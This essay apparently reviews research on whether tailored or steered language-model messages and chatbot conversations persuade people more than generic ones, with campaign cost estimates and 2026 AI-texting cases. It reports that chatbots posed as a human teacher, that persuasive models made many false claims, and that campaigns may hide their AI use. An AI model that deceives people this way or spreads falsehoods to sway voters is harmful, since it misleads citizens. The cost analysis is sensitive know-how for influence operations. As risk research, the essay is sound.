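Much of the disagreement may come from what studies compare tailored messages with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' results on NATO, the tailored messages were 4.66 points more persuasive than the wrongly tailored ones, a significant difference. A researcher who had compared only those two groups would have concluded that tailoring works very well. But the tailored messages were 2.75 points less persuasive than the generic ones, so a campaign would have lost support by using them instead. Most of the personality studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones, so they can't show whether a good match helps or a bad match hurts.

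Whether tailoring appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. In 2024, Summerfield and colleagues found that tailoring improved ratings but not measured attitudes, and later studies have mostly followed that pattern. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes related experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated.

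A tailored message also looks better when the generic message it is compared with is weak. In the political experiments, GPT-4 wrote the generic messages in the role of an expert in persuasion, but the prompt for the generic Rome advertisement asked only for a short ad. The tailored ad was based on at least some idea of what would interest the reader, and a good generic ad might have been too.

Low statistical power probably explains less. Before language models, choosing among real advertisements by people's traits was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best one. If GPT-4's tailoring had improved on its generic messages by that much, the gain would have been about 4 points in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts and about 2 to 3 points in those by Argyle and colleagues. These experiments should have detected gains that large, but all of them could have missed a gain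 of half a point. Research on conversations has the same problem. After an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues in September 2026, GPT-4's advantage from having personal data was no longer statistically significant.

The earlier experiment may have found a larger gain because it matched advertisements to viewers using people's measured reactions, whereas GPT-4 tailored messages using only a few facts about the reader.

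### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4, which is now several generations old, wrote all the messages in the political experiments that compared how tailored and generic messages affect attitudes. Hackenburg and Margetts expected later models, or other ways of using models, to produce gains from tailoring that their own study had not found.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations, so it measured behavior rather than ratings. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worst in both, which fits the results from GPT-4.

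In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had models write personalized messages on ten issues for American participants. The models received each reader's demographic details, political orientation, and own description of an important personal value. The final sample was 835 people, including a control group that read neutral texts.

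GPT-4's personalized messages changed attitudes no more than the neutral texts did. A small open-weight model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments had about three times the effect of GPT-4 and a 73% larger effect than the same model without that training. Further training with a method related to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) had no significant additional effect.

Every model received personal information, so the study can't measure how much tailoring adds to a message's persuasiveness. But it shows that appealing to a personal value the reader described in their own words is not enough to make a message persuasive. GPT-4's failure to persuade is surprising, since it moved people by several points in the earlier experiments. The study was also not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not published their plan before collecting data, so it needs repeating.

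Larger models alone may not make tailored messages much more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models and found that each increase in size improved persuasiveness by less than the last. But that study concerns how persuasive models are in general, and a newer model could still be much better at working out what a particular group cares about.

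In 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts proposed two experiments that would test steering more directly. One would fine-tune a model for microtargeting instead of just prompting it. The other would test whether models that match a group's opinions more closely are better at persuading that group.

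## Does tailoring matter when the model holds a conversation?

Tailoring seems to matter only a little in conversation. In the largest experiment so far, giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to made it more persuasive by less than half a percentage point. Telling it to use more facts added about two points. But even a chatbot given no personal information can respond to what someone says, so these experiments measure only what the information adds to an ordinary conversation, not the full effect tailoring might have.

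### The largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 19 models and 707 political positions. They count 76,977 participants in total, but some of the 42,357 people who took part are counted more than once. Participants could stop after two turns and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

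Participants who only read a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 points on average, and those who had a conversation with it moved by 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message, but their experiments were much smaller.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. These figures don't separate tailored conversations from untailored ones.

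### Three ways to use personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring a conversation:

- **Prompting.** The prompt included the person's initial rating of the political statement and their own written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on successful conversations from the first experiment. About half of these came with the person's rating and explanation, plus nine other facts, such as their age, party, ideology and trust in AI.
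- **A personalized reward model.** At each turn, a reward model picked the most promising of 12 or 20 candidate replies. It had learned from 56,283 conversations, and about half the time it also received the personal information.

Personal information added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods. The effect without it was 8.5 points, so tailoring made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method gained more than one point in any experiment.

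The reward model's result is the most informative one for group steering. Unlike a model steered with opinion polls, the reward model was trained on data from people who had been through a persuasive conversation, and it had more information about each of them than a poll of their group could provide. It still gained less than a point, so better data might not be enough to make steering powerful.

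The test may have slightly understated how much tailoring can help, though. The reward model could only choose among 12 replies to the same prompt, and if they all made roughly the same argument, there was little to tailor. A system that drafted very different arguments and picked one for each person might do better.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the small gain from tailoring suggests people don't differ much in how they respond to the same message.

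### What an untailored chatbot can learn

The untailored models received no personal information in advance, but they could read everything people typed. Suppose a chatbot is arguing for the bakers' 4 a.m. bus, and someone replies that they already cycle to work. The chatbot can then bring up icy roads in January, even if it didn't know beforehand that the person was a baker.

The gain of 0.43 points is therefore the benefit of knowing about someone before the conversation starts. Measuring the full value of tailoring would require a comparison with a chatbot that ignored what people told it, and people might find such a chatbot unpersuasive just because it was annoying. The 3.6 points that GPT-4.5 gained from conversation may partly come from adapting to what people said. But a conversation also takes longer than a short message and contains more arguments, so it is hard to say how much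 of the gain is due to adaptation.

Steering is probably less useful in a conversation than in a leaflet, because a chatbot can ask people what they care about, while a leaflet's author has to guess. Steering might still help with the opening message, or with people who give one-word answers.

Some forms of adaptation didn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. One told the model to appeal to the person's core moral values, and another told it to draw out the person's views before arguing. Both did worse than a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers caution that these techniques may work better for human persuaders, who might seem more empathetic.

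### Facts and persuasion training

The most successful prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence. The table compares its gain over the basic prompt with other gains from the same experiments.

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 8.5 points | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 |
| Using a reward model with open-weight models | 7.3 points | 2.3 |
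| Using a reward model with leading commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models on successful conversations | 7.3 points | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 points | 3.5 |

The largest gain in the table came from an ordinary update by OpenAI. A campaign could have gotten that gain without collecting any data about voters.

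Persuasion training helped weaker models the most. In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, a reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model was choosing the small model's replies. Someone copying the method would also need tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers had measured people's attitudes.

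With commercial models that were already good at persuading, the reward model added only 0.6 points, not much more than personal information did.

The number of checkable claims a system makes seems to explain much of the difference between more and less persuasive systems. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise.

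### More claims, less accuracy

Many of those claims were false. A model with web access checked 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the prompt asked for facts and 78% with other prompts. The reward model also made open-weight models about 2 percentage points less accurate.

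The false claims were probably a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

The researchers also estimated that a system combining the best model, prompt, training and use of personal information would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation in the experiments. The other results suggest that personal information contributed little.

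### Why did tailoring seem to work in debates?

An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

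In the original analysis, people who debated GPT-4 when it had personal data about them had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who had no such data. When GPT-4 had no personal data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better when they had the data.

The 81% figure is an increase in odds, so it doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. A simpler analysis put the advantage over human debaters at 0.36 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

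The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. That difference was only just significant in the original analysis (p = 0.04), and it was no longer significant after the researchers' later *Author Correction*. Tailoring may therefore have had no effect, though each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, far too few to measure a small gain.

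If the benefit was real, the design of the debates might account for it:

- The researchers told participants which side to argue. Someone who defends school uniforms only because of a random assignment reveals little about their own views, so personal data could tell GPT-4 things that the debate didn't.
- GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. It had no room to pile up facts, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more.
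- Participants had to argue back. In most conditions, they ended up more convinced of the side they had defended. Part of an opponent's success may therefore have been preventing people from persuading themselves.

The first two conditions also hold in many arguments under social media posts, where comments have to be short and commenters know little about their readers. Tailoring might be more useful there than in a long private chat. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) similarly suggests that findings about tailoring may conflict because studies used personal information in different ways.

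### Chatbots in three elections

Many people already have a favorite candidate, so persuading them should be harder in an election than on an unfamiliar policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

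*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the US experiment. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's stated political preferences. The conversations shifted support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

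Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to a model that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
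| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures combine the effects of two models supporting opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of one campaign's chatbot alone. For example, the share of people choosing Carney rose by 5.0 points over a conversation with the model that supported him.

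In an analysis reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, tailoring at first looked like the most persuasive of the strategies the models used in these experiments. This kind of analysis can easily mislead, because people who talk openly about their views give a model more information to tailor its arguments to and may also be easier to persuade.

The Polish experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning some people to a model that didn't tailor its arguments. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's effect on vote choice. This is a better test, but it was too imprecise to detect a gain of half a point, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect on voting for Trzaskowski ran from 4.5 to 14.4 points. The experiment also found no significant difference when the researchers told the model to avoid facts, even though facts clearly mattered in Canada, where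 talking to a model backing Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points in an ordinary conversation but by only 2.5 when the model had to avoid facts.

Tailoring may have helped with turnout in Poland. The ordinary version of the pro-Trzaskowski model raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. Without tailoring, the effect was 5.2 points smaller, a significant difference. But the versions that avoided facts or specifics also seemed to do worse. The researchers compared all of these versions with the same ordinary one, so an unusually good result for that version could explain the whole pattern. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such benefit from tailoring.

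Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to real campaigns. Knowing this might have made them more suspicious of the chatbot, but they also had a reason to keep talking to it that most voters wouldn't have.

### Newer models

Models have become more persuasive since these experiments, but nothing suggests that tailoring is the reason. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The topics were whether to raise the US minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges.

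In the first of two experiments, conversations with four of the models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a real campaign video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, so they aren't comparable with average movements on a scale from 0 to 100. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study.

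Chen and colleagues conclude that all seven models outperform standard campaign advertisements, but the second experiment, which introduced the three newest models, didn't include any advertisements. The comparison also gives the chatbots more time to persuade, since the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. Voters who would watch an advertisement might not stay for a conversation that long.

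The newer results also complicate the conclusion about facts. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues, but it had no overall advantage over a plain prompt. With the information prompt, the effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10.4 to 13.7 for Grok 4, and fell from 20.4 to 11.0 for GPT-5. The increases for Claude and Grok were small compared with the uncertainty, but OpenAI's models did worse with the information prompt in both experiments.

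To find out why, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Two of these, asking about the person's situation and responding directly to what they had said, are forms of tailoring. Neither was associated with less persuasion, unlike arguing against the person and hedging. Citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone phone their state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, and GPT-5 made many of them with the plain prompt.

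But the researchers didn't assign these strategies at random. A chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person already sounds convinced, in which case the call to action is a sign of persuasion rather than a cause. The ratings for tailoring have the same problem, so they are consistent with the idea that an untailored chatbot benefits from adapting during the conversation but can't confirm it.

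Models can now beat very good human persuaders too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the human side included four world debating champions. If any campaign can subscribe to such a model, knowing a little more about each voter may not give one campaign much advantage over another.

### Getting people to act

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's opinions or what they said they would do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured whether 14,779 British adults signed real petitions, using their names and email addresses, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. In the first of its two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a non-political conversation. In the second, which tested different strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.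 People also became more willing to donate to the organization behind the petition.

The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it came last of eight strategies for getting people to sign (16.2 points). A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies came first (23.7 points). The correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. A campaign would be unwise to rely on such a correlation, although the experiments could have missed a moderate one because they had only 15 and eight conditions, respectively.

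Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from those who did. A campaign trying to get people to act might therefore gain more from finding its existing supporters than from tailoring its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailored messages shifted attitudes slightly more than untailored ones did, but we can infer little from this about whether tailoring would produce more signatures, donations or votes.

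### Five days of personalized advice

A chatbot can learn little about someone in a single conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and a third received no personal information.

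People who talked to either personalized version rated it as much more personalized than the ordinary one. But they didn't feel significantly closer to it, find it more competent or become more comfortable asking chatbots for advice. Closeness and perceived competence rose over the five days for all three versions, so talking to a chatbot every day seems to have mattered more than the tailoring.

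Tailoring may have put people off at first. After the first session, people who had talked to either personalized version were less willing to follow its advice, though the gap had narrowed considerably by the end of the week. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon can feel intrusive. But the version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day, so knowledge about the person can't explain its result. The instruction to personalize may have changed how it talked.

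Two findings suggest that memory could matter more over time. Disclosure of personal information rose faster from day to day among people who used the version with a memory, and they also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task. If people tell a chatbot more because it remembers, it will have more information to use later. But both results were exploratory and could be due to chance, and people did not accept more of its impossible suggestions.

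The trial did not involve politics or any attempt to change people's opinions. It was also too small to detect a gain like the 0.43 points in the British experiments. The researchers designed it to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, a gain of 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations.

### What a longer history might add

None of these experiments tested political persuasion by a chatbot that someone had used for months. Such a chatbot might have a record of the person's job, illnesses, family quarrels and past changes of mind, which would be much more informative than nine facts from a questionnaire. The person might also trust it more. The company that runs the chatbot would normally hold this history, so a campaign would need the company's help or the user's permission to use it.

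The experiments also didn't test persuasive conversations with a model steered by Group Preference Optimization (GPO) or fine-tuned on one group's opinions. The closest test used the personalized reward model, which relied on data about individuals rather than groups.

Whether such tests are practical depends on the size of the benefit. With a standard deviation of 25 points and no adjustment for people's earlier opinions, an experiment would need about 53,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. If a long history produced a gain ten times as large, about 530 people in each group would be enough.

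## Does steering make an influence campaign cheaper?

Steering probably makes most influence campaigns only slightly cheaper. It lowers the cost of finding out what a group thinks and writing for it, but a campaign that has to pay for people's attention spends nearly all its money on getting that attention. Steering could save a larger share of the total cost for someone who can reach many different groups almost for free, such as the owner of a network of fake accounts.

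### Where the money goes

A campaign has five main kinds of cost:

- **Data:** The campaign has to find out what a group thinks. Steering can lower this cost, except for groups too narrow for published polls to cover.
- **Writing:** Any good language model makes drafts nearly free, so steering has little left to save.
- **Testing:** A steered model can help discard weak drafts, but it predicts persuasion too poorly to replace tests on real people. Tailoring can even make testing more expensive, since ten messages for ten groups need ten tests.
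- **Exposure:** The campaign pays for advertisements, texts or canvassers. Steering barely changes this cost.
- **Discovery:** A campaign can lose votes, donors or accounts if people find out what it is doing. Steering might make a fake group member harder to spot, but tailoring also gives opponents several versions of a message to compare.

The cost per persuaded person is the cost of reaching one person divided by the persuasive effect per person reached. If a leaflet costs $1 to deliver and wins over one baker in 50, each persuaded baker costs $50. With the other costs included, the formula is:

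C = (F / N + c + d) / e

- C is the cost per persuaded person.
- F is the fixed cost of data, writing and testing.
- N is the number of people reached.
- c is the cost of exposure per person.
- d is the expected loss from discovery per person reached.
- e is the persuasive effect as a fraction, so 5 percentage points is 0.05.

Steering can make F smaller or e larger. A smaller F hardly matters in a big campaign, because spending $10,000 on research and writing adds only 2 cents per person if the campaign reaches 500,000 people.

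### Chatbots against video advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of campaign costs. It puts the cost per persuaded person at $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for video advertisements. The researchers didn't steer the chatbots toward any group, but their figures show what share of the total cost steering could affect.

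In the first of two experiments, 5,198 people either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Each raised support for the policy by about 16 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 7 points higher five weeks later.

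The second experiment had 5,267 participants and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and replaced the teacher with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements increased the share of people on their side by about the same amount. On the full five-point scale of agreement, the advertisements did slightly better.

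The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks. Only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Advertising therefore cost $3.63 per conversation, and running the model cost another 5 cents.

In a second round, the researchers offered people $1 to chat. This brought in 102 conversations for $264.35, but people said nothing in 59% of all the chats they opened. The researchers also worked out the price of hiring chat participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

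| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

For the first row, $3.68 / 0.05 is about $74. For the last row, campaign professionals said a thousand views cost about $50 in the 2024 election. That is 5 cents per view, and $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

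The 5-point effect is close to the average across three related questions about immigrants and college, measured after five weeks. Using the 7-point effect for the tuition question alone would make every method about 29% cheaper without changing how they rank by cost.

Chen and colleagues call the result a cost per vote, but they measured agreement with a policy. Someone can change their mind about tuition and still vote for the same party. The real cost of a vote could be far higher, since Kalla and Broockman's review of field experiments in general elections found that campaign contact had no effect on average.

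The final version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this version puts the cost at $48 to $75 for chatbots and still $100 for traditional methods. The first experiment now has 5,150 participants, but the conclusion is the same.

### Are chatbots really cheaper?

The video's assumed effect is one hundredth of the chatbot's, even though both did equally well in the experiments. People at home can look away from a video, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain a day after people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

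The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often persuade hardly anyone and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. But they assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. They acknowledge that this may overstate what chatbots can do, and they noticed that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

The table shows how the cost per persuaded person depends on how much of the experimental effect carries over to the real world. The chatbot column is based on the $3.68 conversations.

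| Share of the effect that survives | Video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

The published comparison uses the video's cost from the top row and the chatbot's cost from the bottom row. Within any single row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the video, only because a conversation costs 74 times as much as a view.

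Nobody asked the experts about chatbots, which may keep more than 14% of their effect. Someone who replies to a chatbot has probably read at least some of what it wrote, while a YouTube viewer may not have been watching. But even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect and video keeps only 14%, the experts' median, the chatbot costs $74 and video costs $7. Video is cheaper than the $74 chatbot if it keeps more than about 1.4% of its effect, and cheaper than the $48 one if it keeps more than about 2.1%.

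The cost of persuading someone also depends on the price of a view. A thousand unskippable views cost $2.70 to $8.10 by Google's own figures, much less than the $50 that the professionals reported. At Google's prices, video would cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded person even if 1% of its effect survived.

Assuming the worst about video makes sense when estimating how dangerous chatbots could be by comparison, but it is a poor way to predict what a campaign would buy.

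Newer models make chatbots more cost-effective, but not nearly enough to reverse the ranking. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a video on immigration. If that advantage lasted, the $74 would fall to about $49. The models followed the researchers' instructions in all but one conversation, in which Claude discussed both sides instead, so a campaign wouldn't have had to spend much to get around refusals.

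Which side the chatbot argues for may matter more than tailoring does. In the second of the 2026 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the two liberal policies by 26 points and supporters by 12. At the same price per conversation, persuading a supporter would cost more than twice as much as persuading an opponent. But different people heard each side, so the gap may come from the audience rather than the model.

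### How many people can a chatbot reach?

A low cost per person isn't much use to a campaign that soon runs out of people. Chen and colleagues estimated how far each method could go:

- Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500.
- A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000, assuming that 1% of the effect survives. At 14%, the figure would be 294,000.
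- Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations in which the person replied at least twice, and persuade about 57,000.

The Meta estimate is probably too high. The advertisements came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign, and the researchers extrapolated from 8,253 people to half the adults in the country. The most willing people might also reply first, so later conversations would cost more.

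### What would tailoring save?

If steering made all the drafting and computing free, the cost of a conversation would fall from $3.68 to $3.63, and the cost per persuaded person would fall from about $74 to about $73.

A more persuasive message would save more money. In the largest experiment on conversations, personal information made models about 5% more persuasive. A gain of that size would cut the cost from $74 to about $70, before paying for the data.

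The gain is worth about 18 cents per conversation (5% of $3.68). A campaign of 10,000 conversations could therefore spend up to $1,840 on steering before it lost money. If each survey response cost the same as a Prolific conversation, that would pay for about 770 responses, which is too few to study a small group with a random sample.

The saving could be much larger or smaller than this, since the evidence on tailoring is so mixed:

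| Effect of tailoring | Where the figure comes from | New cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% more persuasive | Matching tested video advertisements to viewers | $43 |
| 5% more persuasive | Giving a chatbot personal information | $70 |
| 22% less persuasive | Messages that GPT-4 tailored from personal details (not a significant difference) | $94 |

Only the middle figure comes from conversations, so the other two are rough guides.

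### When could steering save more?

Steering is more useful to a campaign with many audiences, few staff and almost free distribution. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a campaign for a 4 a.m. bus wants to reach 10,000 people in 20 trades. It could pay people $500 per trade to research and write a message, use a steered model for $25 per trade, or have an ordinary model write one generic message for $25. If every message persuades 1% of its readers, the campaign pays $100 for each person it persuades with the human-written messages, $5 with the steered ones and $0.25 with the generic one.

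| Message | Preparation | Cost if exposure is free | Cost if exposure is $3 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people for each trade | $10,000 | $100 | $400 |
| Written by a steered model for each trade | $500 | $5 | $305 |
| One generic message | $25 | $0.25 | $300.25 |

Using the steered model instead of human writers cuts a campaign's cost by 95% when reaching people is free, but by only 24% when the campaign has to pay for exposure. So tailoring with the model benefits campaigns most when they don't pay to reach people.

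But the generic message is cheaper still. To be worth the extra money, the steered messages have to be only 1.6% more persuasive than the generic one when exposure costs $3, but 20 times as persuasive when exposure is free. A campaign with free exposure can therefore usually persuade more people by sending the generic message to a wider audience instead of improving it.

There are exceptions. If the campaign has already reached every baker in town, it can persuade more of them only with a better message. A generic message may also fail completely with some groups, for example if it refers to a holiday they don't celebrate. An ordinary model can translate the message into twenty languages, but it may leave in an argument that makes no sense to half the readers.

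Foreign propagandists might benefit for this reason. Steering could also help messages reach more people if people share messages that sound like their own group, but the experiments on tailoring have measured attitudes, not sharing.

### What do people think of AI outreach?

Conversations that annoy people may hurt a campaign later. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

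People then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average answer changed when the campaign used AI instead of a person, and when it aimed to persuade instead of inform.

| Outcome | AI, US | AI, UK | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |
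| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Feeling that it threatens their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

AI use made people think worse of the campaign but didn't make them less willing to talk. In the cost formula, this would leave the cost of the first conversation about the same but raise the cost of later ones, as more people avoid the campaign. However, people were reacting to a description, and they may behave differently when they receive a text.

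Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no sign that persuasion seemed even worse when it came from a machine, though they had expected it to. In Britain, the penalties for persuasion and for using AI partly overlapped, so a campaign already trying to persuade people lost less by using AI. British people who dislike political conversations were also relatively more open to AI than to a human campaigner, perhaps because they find a machine less awkward to argue with.

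These penalties give campaigns a reason to hide that they are using a chatbot, although some states require the chatbot to identify itself. Hiding it might not make the chatbot more persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, half the chatbots introduced themselves as AI and half as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas. The chatbots posing as Nicole were no more persuasive than those that said they were AI, either immediately or five weeks later.

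### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI to talk to voters in 2026, but mostly to speak for a candidate rather than to imitate voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes companies that train chatbots to sound like the candidate. A human usually writes and sends the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies.

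One of these companies, Convos, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. Another, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. It also says that 5 to 10% of people respond, which would be at least 125,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the company counts just the longer exchanges as conversations.

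The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The message supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and offered to answer questions about her record. Just over 10,000 people (about 0.9%) replied.

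Taylor won easily, but nobody has measured whether the chatbot helped. If each conversation had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the chatbot would have persuaded about 500 people, far too few to change the result. The text itself might have influenced some of the million people who didn't reply.

At that response rate, a campaign has to send about 110 texts to get one conversation. Texting would be cheaper than the Meta advertisements, which cost the researchers $3.63 per conversation, only if each text cost less than about 3.3 cents. The news reports on Convos and Vector Political don't give prices, so it isn't clear which is cheaper.

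Other results come from companies that sell these services. TelcoNews reports that the companies behind IONCandidate, another texting service, sent nearly 71,000 texts in one campaign and got a 2% response rate and 115 donations, or about one donation for every 600 texts. Without a comparison group that got ordinary texts, it's impossible to tell from these figures how many donations were due to AI. Even ordinary political texts can raise turnout slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

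These services might make steering cheaper later, because they collect data as they run. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos tells campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. A campaign could use such records to steer a model toward a group of voters without paying for a survey. But the records would describe the 1% of people who reply to political texts, who may be quite different from those who don't.

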